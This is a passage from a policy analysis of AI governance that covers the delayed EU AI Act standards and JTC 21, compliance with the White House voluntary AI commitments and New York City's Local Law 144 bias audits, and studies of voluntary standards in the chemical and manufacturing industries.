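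Missing standards were one of several causes. The same recital also mentions delays in setting up national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, had asked for a two-year pause, complaining that EU rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. By then the Commission was trying to simplify digital law in general.

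The duties never legally depended on the standards. In August 2026, the hiring vendor could have examined its data, tested the tool and documented its own method, but without knowing whether an authority would accept that method. Small firms would have found this hardest. The missing standards were therefore a good practical reason to delay, and probably the strongest one. Legislators could have kept the date and asked authorities to be lenient at first, but they chose to give firms more time.

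That choice means that, until December 2027, job applicants have to rely on older discrimination and data protection law when a hiring tool treats them unfairly. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems, though vendors that frequently update their software may not keep the exemption for long.

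The postponement also weakens the claim that standards adapt faster than law. The EU had a law ready with a start date, but a large part of it had to wait for a committee to finish the standards. Supporters of standards could fairly reply that the Commission gave JTC 21 two years to do unusually difficult work. But using standards in place of regulation would give committees the same difficult work, with no law to fall back on if they did not finish it.

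### What firms expect to pay

Robert Kilian, Linda Jäck and Dominik Ebel interviewed European AI providers for *European AI Standards* (2025), a study of how firms would implement the Act's standards. Some of the smaller firms expected to spend around €100,000 a year on compliance staff and to use a noticeable share of their founders' time. These estimates may be too high, because the firms had not yet seen the final standards and most would have preferred lighter rules.

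In an earlier study for the Commission, published in 2021, Andrea Renda and colleagues reached a similar estimate. They calculated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and about €71,400 a year to maintain. Maintenance would cost a start-up with €1 million in sales about 7% of its revenue, but a company with €100 million in sales less than 0.1%. A firm that already has such a system, as makers of medical devices do, would pay much less to extend it to AI.

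To reduce this difference, the Act lets providers scale their quality management to their size. The Omnibus also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized firms. Harmonised standards could save small firms money too, because a start-up without a legal department can follow a published method instead of paying a lawyer to interpret Article 10. The savings depend on how readable the standards are and how many a firm needs.

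Timing also affects the cost. The interviewed firms generally expected to need about a year to implement a standard. They will have more than 13 months to implement EN 18286 before December 2027, but only about two months for the bias standard if the Commission cites it in October 2027. Many will probably start from the draft and risk having to redo some of the work.

### Acceptable risk under prEN 18228

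Under the draft on risk management, a provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and checks whether the controls work. ELOT describes the draft's scope as risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, specifically excluding risks to the organisation itself. This improves on a test plan that counts only the business's own losses, because the provider has to consider harm to the applicant.

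The provider must also establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the draft does not specify acceptable levels of risk. Suppose two vendors sell tools that each screen 10,000 qualified men and 10,000 qualified women a year, and both tools select 80% of the men and reject the other 2,000. The first vendor accepts a gap of up to 2 percentage points between the selection rates of men and women, so its tool can reject up to 2,200 of the women. The second accepts a gap of up to 10 points, so its tool can reject up to 3,000. Both limits could be objective criteria, in the sense that anyone with the data could check whether the tool meets them.

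The wording closely resembles the scope of ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, which also leaves the acceptable level of risk to the manufacturer. This has worked tolerably well in medicine, but there an outside body reviews the manufacturer's reasoning for most devices above the lowest risk class. A vendor of hiring software reviews its own reasoning, and an authority may look at it only after something has gone wrong.

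JTC 21's draft sets no limits. A single limit for every AI system would make little sense, but JTC 21 could have set limits for particular uses, or at least required providers to justify a gap above some figure. Article 9 of the Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but doesn't give a figure either.

The European Commission's checklist for assessing standards could make this a problem. According to the Commission, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in a way that can be checked objectively. An assessor can verify that the second vendor's tool stays within 10 points, but not that 10 points is acceptable. If the Commission applied the checklist strictly, it could reject the draft or ask for more detail. It is more likely to let the provider choose the level and leave authorities to challenge the worst choices,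 since a rejection would leave firms with no standard on risk.

### The two court rulings

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make it harder to treat these standards as a private matter. The first, in 2016, concerned a youth centre in Dublin that cracked because the crushed rock used to build it contained pyrite, which swells. The builder, James Elliott Construction, had bought the rock from Irish Asphalt, and their contract dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such materials. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the standard. The Court of Justice said it could, because a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, even though a private body wrote it. It relied partly on the Commission's role in requesting and monitoring the standard.

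In the second case, two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' copyright and sales. In March 2024 the Court ruled that the public interest in free access to the law outweighed those commercial interests. The ruling therefore gives someone who wants to read EN 18286 a strong case for free access that a reader of an ordinary ISO standard lacks.

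Neither ruling decided how open the drafting has to be. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, an April 2026 letter, points out that the Court took no position on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

### Who sits on JTC 21

In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it identified worked for companies or consultancies. The European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

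The two figures may conflict less than they seem to. A self-employed consultant could be counted as independent in the questionnaire and as a business representative by the campaigners. The Commission did not report how many experts answered the questionnaire, and those who cared most about inclusiveness may have been the most likely to reply. A list of members and their employers would settle the matter, but the official platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

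Civil society has a real presence in JTC 21. ETUC reported that about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, including representatives of consumers, trade unions, small firms and equality bodies. Small Business Standards, the association for small firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and prEN 18228. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

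The EU partly funds the standards work of ANEC and ETUC, with grants averaging €1.37 million and €366,000 a year respectively. These grants cover all their work on standards, from machinery to AI, whereas a large technology company can assign several full-time employees to AI alone. The Commission concedes that organisations such as ANEC and ETUC struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of technical skills.

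### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. Her announcement, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, explains that the standards bodies would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights.

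The European Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect before citation, and that the Court's ruling on free access therefore does not apply to drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, because those rules would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs.

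The point about expertise is fair, but it is not a reason to withhold affiliations, because JTC 21 could publish each expert's employer without excluding anyone. The legal argument about drafts is stronger, but it means the public gets a right to read the text only after the committee has made its choices. A reader of the finished bias standard could see that vendors may choose their own limits, but not which companies argued for this.

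CEN and CENELEC defended their procedures in an annex to the Commission's reply. Under their rules, only participating organisations can see working documents, but anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national body during the public enquiry. They also pointed to a public website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. The public enquiry is their best argument, but the October 2025 measures weaken it because JTC 21 may now leave the comments for a later version.

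On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to push for more openness and made several non-binding suggestions.

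After the Commission cites a harmonised standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still formally object that it does not fully meet the Act's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. An objection to the bias standard could force a public argument about how much inequality the EU will accept. But firms would already be relying on the standard by then, and the Commission would be judging a text it had itself approved.

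## How well AI firms have complied with voluntary commitments and with a binding audit law

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to have their hiring software audited for bias. These two schemes provide better evidence of how well firms comply than the EU's duties for high-risk AI, which do not apply until December 2027.

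### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first seven companies to sign the White House's voluntary commitments. Eight more signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments: to attack their own models in search of faults (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, help people recognise AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can do, study harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who obtains them can run a copy. The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and created no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

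Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked compliance themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as in the commitments, such as whether a company has an insider threat programme. They then searched for what each company had published by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, research papers and safety policies. A company earned a point if its own documents showed that it had met the indicator, and nothing if the documents were inadequate or the researchers found none. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

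On average, the 16 companies met 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

### What the scores cannot show

A company that missed points may still have kept its commitments, because only one of the eight, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with good defences against spies also has a reason not to describe them. The 17% therefore measures how little companies disclosed about security, and their actual security could be better. It could also be worse, because the researchers relied on the companies' own accounts and did not inspect anything.

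Some commitments were also a poor fit for some companies. Wang and colleagues note that companies that mostly do not develop models had still promised to protect model weights. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date. The Frontier Model Forum's members had a small advantage because one indicator is whether a company takes part in a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information.

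The scores are a poor measure of how much a company did. A company earns one point for "Advance AI safety research" whether it publishes a modest paper or employs a hundred researchers. The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed. OpenAI had hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do such testing. To measure the effect of the commitments, researchers would need to know what the companies would have done anyway, and there is no obvious comparison group of similar companies that did not sign.

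Even which models the promises covered is debatable. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company that signed in July and never built a model more powerful than GPT-4 could argue that most of its promises had not yet taken effect.

The study has a more basic limit for fairness, because a company could have scored 100% without ever comparing how its model treats men and women. The seventh commitment covers research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but its four indicators are whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. This gap comes from the commitment itself. The researchers took the indicators from the detailed text under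 its title, which did not include a duty to test for bias. The public reporting commitment lists fairness and bias as examples of societal risks, so a company could earn a point partly by discussing them.

Even with these limits, 53% is a poor result for voluntary promises. The signatories were rich companies that had made the promises publicly, and a web page explaining how they were keeping each one would have cost them almost nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be tailored to each company's role, specify what evidence would show they have been met, and require a public progress report, for example after six months.

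### Later pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a framework for managing severe risks. The framework would define the level at which a risk became intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

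METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, listed 12 of the 20 companies (60%) as having published a framework by March 2025. This figure is easier to interpret than the White House scores because the companies had promised a document by a set date, which anyone could check. Still, a published framework may be of little value. Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline with a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six.

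Companies have also disagreed with outsiders about what they promised. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation for the model weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

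Companies weakened other pledges when keeping them threatened their position in the market. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further. Its September 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' capabilities, but in February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

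Anthropic's argument may be right, but it is a reason not to rely on one company's promise. If pausing only makes sense when competitors pause too, a voluntary pledge to pause is most likely to fail when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage. Fairness raises a similar problem on a smaller scale, because a vendor that delays its hiring tool to fix a bias can lose customers to one that does not.

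These cases concern pledges that companies wrote or negotiated for themselves. An advantage of a formal standard is that a company following it cannot rewrite it. Anthropic can change its own policy at any time, but if it stopped following ISO/IEC 42001, customers and auditors would notice. California's law for frontier developers goes a little further by requiring them to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks, though they may still weaken the frameworks.

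### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. It covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning or similar methods to screen applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

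The auditor calculates results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. If the tool selects people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. In both cases, the auditor must also report the impact ratio.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The hiring tool from the earlier example has a ratio of 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's threshold, but would comply as long as the employer published that number. The law therefore resembles a compulsory test method standard more than a ban on biased tools. The council hoped that publicity would reduce bias, since applicants could avoid employers with bad results and employers would want better ones.

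The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mainly deals with matters such as unpaid wages and deceptive selling, wrote the detailed rules and enforces the law.

### Null compliance among 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs, about five months after enforcement began. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

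The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may have posted nothing because it uses no such tool. It may use one but have decided that the law does not cover it, or never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent its notices by email, or put the audit on a page that the students did not find. It may also have carried out an audit, disliked the results and kept them secret. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, so they cannot confirm whether the employer complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

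The problem comes mostly from how the law defines the tools it covers. The department's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a human. Suppose two companies buy the same CV-scoring software. One interviews whoever gets the highest scores, while the other gives the software's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight. Only the first needs an audit, although the software may harm the same people in the same way at both companies. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, each company decides for itself whether the rules cover its use of a tool. Applicants cannot check that decision and have no formal way to challenge it.

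Businesses helped create this room for discretion. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, cites research on the public comments about the draft rules, which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool. Supporters of standards sometimes argue that industry can capture lawmaking as well as standards committees, and this is a good example.

Employers also have financial and legal reasons to avoid an audit. At $1,500 a day, one continuing violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. If an audit cost $20,000 (an illustrative figure), an employer that cared only about money would expect to save by auditing only if it thought its chance of receiving the maximum penalty was above about 3.7%. A published ratio below 0.8 also gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim, and neither the city nor the federal government offers protection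 to employers who publish one. A cautious lawyer might therefore put more effort into keeping a client outside the law's definition than into finding an auditor.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. This change in behaviour would not show up in a count of posted audits. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the law does not require anyone to audit the recruiters who took over the work.

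### What the published audits contain

Marissa Gerchick and her colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding every audit they could between July 2023 and early November 2024, and collected 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so this is another case of null compliance, in which a missing audit doesn't show whether a company broke the law.

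In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women. This is compatible with the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, because that study counted individual ratios and each report contained about 30. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 71% of reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one low result. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that nearly all its ratios are above the threshold even if its tool does badly for one group.

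The published ratios are probably better than those of the tools in general use, because an employer with a bad result can drop the tool, decide that the law doesn't cover it, or not publish. Employers also choose and pay their auditors, who had few reasons to be strict. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most of the people the tools had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

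Some of the audits could not have detected bias. The law lets an auditor use "test data" when an employer has too little real data, but it does not specify what the test data should look like. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so the audit did not test the hiring tool.

Audits that used real data could also be hard to interpret, because the law allows several employers to pool their data and post the same audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appear to have published results from the same underlying analyses. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. This matters because employers set different cut-off scores, and a tool that is fair at one cut-off can be unfair at another.

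The median rule can hide the same kind of difference. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 500 from each score above the median. An audit that follows the rules would report an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them come from one group and 20 from the other, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

Auditors also calculated impact ratios inconsistently. An impact ratio divides a group's rate by the highest rate of any group, so it should never exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors differed over which groups to consider when choosing the comparison group, which the definition did not specify precisely enough.

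### How missing data can hide a low ratio

In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the sex or race of some applicants. The law lets auditors leave these applicants out of the calculation if they report how many there were. The following example shows how leaving them out can cause problems.

| Applicants | Applied | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
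| Women | 1,000 | 450 | 45% |
| Sex unknown | 500 | 155 | 31% |

The auditor publishes an impact ratio of 45% / 50% = 0.90, which is above 0.8. But the 500 unknown applicants might have been 250 men, of whom the tool selected 125, and 250 women, of whom it selected 30. The tool would then have selected 625 of 1,250 men, which is still 50%, and 480 of 1,250 women, or 38.4%. The true ratio would be 38.4% / 50% = 0.77, which is below 0.8.

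An outsider cannot see how the missing applicants divide, but can work out the range of possible results. Gerchick and colleagues assume that all the missing applicants belong to the group in question. If *n* is the number of known applicants in the group, *s* the number of them selected and *x* the number of applicants with missing data, the group's selection rate must lie between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

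In the example, the women's rate could be anywhere from 450 / 1,500 = 30% to 950 / 1,500 = 63%. With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could range from 0.60 to 1.27. Far fewer than 500 missing applicants would be enough to cast doubt on the result, because the lower end of the range falls below 0.8 once more than 125 are missing.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits that reported how many people were missing, and found that in the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. These figures show that many of the published ratios are too uncertain to be reassuring, but not that any particular tool was biased.

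Requiring employers to publish how many people with missing data the tool selected would be a small but helpful change to the law. In the example, readers would then see that the tool selected 31% of those people and 47.5% of everyone else, which is a good reason to ask who the people with missing data were.

### The Comptroller's audit

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

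The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the employer had posted the results properly, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits and gains business if employers expect stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same numbers.

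The 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several of them, so this doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But the review covered only companies that researchers already knew had published an audit. It left out employers that had published nothing, where the more serious violations are likely to be.

The department mostly waited for complaints and received few. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and would continue its "education-first approach". The Comptroller's staff found one reason for the low number of complaints. When they phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain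 to the employer accused of breaking the law.

Even a working helpline would catch only some violations, because applicants who receive no notice may not know that the employer used a covered tool. Wright and colleagues thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the department had this power and rarely used it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, ask for demonstrations of the tools and monitor whether employers audit them every year. But it declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt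 add that the department may still review some of those potential violations.

### Enforcement since the audit

Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. In March, Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the council that the department had conducted more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations in the previous year. He also described a $38.9 million settlement with Starbucks over a law on workers' schedules. Testifying again in May, he listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchises, employment agencies and a car dealer, and announced the largest authorised staff in the department's history. He did not mention Local Law 144 either time.

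The same department enforced both the audit law and the scheduling law in the Starbucks case. A barista whose manager changes her shifts without notice knows that it happened and what she lost, but a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know whether she was wronged or what she lost. A complaint-based system can therefore work well for scheduling and badly for algorithms, even if the department's staff are diligent and competent.

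Enforcement may become tougher. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described a department with more money and a new data analysis division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research on how such tools affect employees. So far, the evidence of tougher enforcement consists of warnings from lawyers, who also sell advice on preparing for it. No penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026, more than three years after enforcement began.

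### Comparing the two records

The 53% average for the voluntary commitments and the 5% of employers that posted an audit measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that companies keep promises better than they obey laws.

| | White House commitments | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the researchers counted | 16 companies that had signed | 391 employers, an unknown number of them covered |
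| What they looked for | Public evidence on 30 indicators | A posted audit or notice |
| Result | 53% on average | 18 audits and 13 notices |
| Duty to test for bias | None specified | Yearly impact ratios by sex and race |
| Penalty | None | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day |

All 16 companies had agreed to the White House commitments, but the number of New York's 391 employers that used a tool covered by the law is unknown, so their compliance rate can't be calculated. If 20 did, the 18 posted audits would mean 90% compliance, and if 200 did, 9%. The tasks also differ in difficulty. A company can earn a point for advancing safety research by describing work it was already doing, while an employer has to hire an auditor every year and publish numbers that could be used against it in court. The signatories were also among the world's best-known AI companies, with policy staff whose job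 includes publishing descriptions of the company's work.

Mistakes are easier to find when a duty is precise. Because Local Law 144 requires a particular number, Gerchick and colleagues could spot impossible ratios and recalculate the effect of missing data. Nobody could check a promise to "empower trust and safety teams" this way. Despite its faults, the law brought results for real hiring tools into public view, by race and sex, and more than half of the audits contained at least one low ratio. The White House commitments required no such figures. A supporter of voluntary standards could fairly answer that a good standard would also be precise, and that the New York rules, with their random test data and median rule, show how badly a public body can write one. ISO's committees would probably have done better on the statistics.

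Technical standards would not have solved the problem of scope. An employer can avoid Local Law 144 by deciding that its tool does not carry enough weight in its employment decisions to be covered. A voluntary standard lets any employer opt out without giving a reason. The New York law's most damaging weakness is therefore also a weakness of voluntary standards, and the employers with the most to hide are the most likely to exploit it.

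Both schemes also relied on firms to publish information that could count against them. When a company disclosed nothing, Wang and colleagues could not tell whether it had failed to act or had acted without reporting it. The students in New York had the same difficulty. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old ones. That would make audits easier to find and harder to replace unnoticed, but it would not identify employers that failed to submit a required audit.

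Finding those employers takes inspection, and the results depend heavily on the inspector. In the comparison of the 32 companies, one reader of the documents found one problem and another found at least 17. The law gives New York the power to demand documents, which nobody had under the White House commitments, but the city has barely used it. Instead of investigating each complaint, New York could more cheaply require every large employer to declare whether it uses software to screen applicants and, if it considers the software exempt, to explain why. The department could then check the declarations and punish false ones, and the 373 employers for which the students found no audit would have to say whether they use such software.

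## The record of voluntary standards in other industries

Voluntary AI standards are too new for anyone to know whether they help the people affected by AI systems. Chemical plants and factories have followed voluntary standards for decades, and governments have recorded their emissions and injuries for much of that time. Researchers can therefore check whether pollution or injuries fell, not only whether firms adopted the right procedures.

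### Comparing firms that join with firms that do not

Suppose factories with a safety certificate have 3 injuries a year per 100 workers, and factories without one have 5. Certification may have reduced injuries, or the factories that applied may already have been safer, which is called a selection effect. Selection can also hide a benefit. If dangerous factories apply because they need the good publicity, as untrustworthy websites did with privacy seals, a certificate that prevents injuries could still look useless.

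One way to deal with this is to match each factory that joined with a similar one that did not and follow both. Suppose both start with 4 injuries per 100 workers, and three years later the certified factory has 3.0 and its match has 3.6. Injuries at the certified factory would probably have fallen by 0.4 anyway, so researchers attribute the other 0.6 to certification. They can also compare each firm with its own earlier record, or look for something that pushed some firms to join but did not otherwise affect their performance.

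None of these methods is as good as assigning firms at random, as in the Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors. Researchers can match factories only on recorded characteristics. A new manager who cares about safety might both apply for the certificate and replace the old machines, and no database would show that the manager was the cause.

### The RSPB's review of 161 schemes

One of the broadest reviews is *Using regulation as a last resort?*, published in 2015 by the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity. It scored 161 voluntary schemes on up to three measures. Most of the schemes dated from the 1990s and 2000s, and they covered subjects from packaging waste to advertising.

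| Measure | What earned a low score | Schemes assessed | Low scores among those assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target achievement | Meeting half of the targets or fewer, or compliance of 50% or less | 91% | 64% |
| Target ambition | Asking for no more than firms would do anyway, or too little to meet the public goal | 30% | 78% |
| Uptake | Half of the relevant firms or fewer taking part | 52% | 57% |

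Overall, 82% of the schemes scored low on at least one measure. A single low score matters because the three measures multiply. In the review's example, a scheme's target is for firms to cut a pollutant by 20%. Half of the industry joins, and 80% of those firms meet the target. If all firms are the same size and the rest cut nothing, the industry's pollution falls by only 0.5 × 0.8 × 20% = 8%.

A scheme can also achieve high compliance by setting an easy target. Large food companies promised to advertise responsibly to children, and monitors they paid found more than 90% compliance. But children saw only slightly less advertising for unhealthy food. The promises typically counted a programme as children's television only if at least 35% to 50% of its viewers were under 12, and many food companies had not signed. A vendor that chooses its own fairness metric could likewise meet it with little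 improvement in fairness.

The 82% figure warrants some caution. The RSPB campaigns for environmental law, which its report calls the bedrock of conservation, so it had an interest in the result, though academics from three universities read a draft. It chose the schemes by searching Google and Google Scholar for phrases such as "voluntary agreement", so it could score only schemes that somebody had written about. Some of its evidence came from press releases and the industries' own reports. The RSPB usually could not tell whether a scheme had caused the changes it recorded.

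The figure also depends on how many measures the charity could apply, because a scheme with three scores has three chances to get a low one. Only about 26 schemes had all three scores, and just one of them had no low score, compared with 24% of the schemes with a single score. The separate results for each measure are therefore more informative than the total.

In the review, 34% of the schemes that operated alongside regulation or financial incentives, or under a credible threat of regulation, avoided low scores altogether, compared with 8% of the rest. The rest include schemes for which the charity found no information about such pressure, so the true difference is uncertain. For meeting their targets, 88% of non-environmental schemes scored low, compared with 53% of environmental ones. An AI fairness standard would belong to the non-environmental group, although that group is a mixture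 of advertising codes, labelling rules, and health and safety schemes.

### Inspections and threats

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel looked more closely at what regulators can do. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The US Environmental Protection Agency encourages companies to look for their own violations, and reduces or waives penalties if they report and correct what they find. A plant that accepts this offer is in effect promising to police itself. Short and Toffel used the plants' later records to work out which had kept that promise.

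Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made the promises under an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were also significantly less likely to keep them.

The result on threats may differ from the RSPB's because the threats were of different kinds. The RSPB counted the prospect of a new law for a whole industry, a prospect that can last for years. A threat against a particular plant may end when the plant promises to improve, leaving it less reason to keep the promise. Selection may also explain some of the difference, since a plant that promises only under threat was probably reluctant from the start.

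The result on past offenders weakens the case for replacing law with standards, because these are the firms whose behaviour most needs to change. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

### Four programmes side by side

Studies of individual programmes have found both failures and successes. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code of conduct. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, and *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied ISO 9001, the quality management standard. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO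 45001 has since replaced.

| Programme | Sample | Outside audit | Result for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | 3,606 US chemical plants, 1987–1996 | No | Pollution fell no faster than at other firms, and perhaps more slowly |
| ISO 14001 | Over 3,000 US plants with major air emissions | Yes | Emissions fell more than at uncertified plants |
| ISO 9001 | Nearly 1,000 companies in California | Yes | Far fewer closures, faster growth, slightly lower injury rates |
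| OHSAS 18001 | US workplaces and a matched comparison group | Yes | Fewer injuries and illnesses |

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association set up the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and the public did not distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

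Under the programme, companies had to keep reducing their waste, but each set its own target, as firms do under the AI bias standards. Companies assessed themselves every year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

American law requires plants to report their toxic emissions, so King and Lenox could check the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. Companies whose plants emitted more than expected were more likely to belong to the program. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than other chemical companies.

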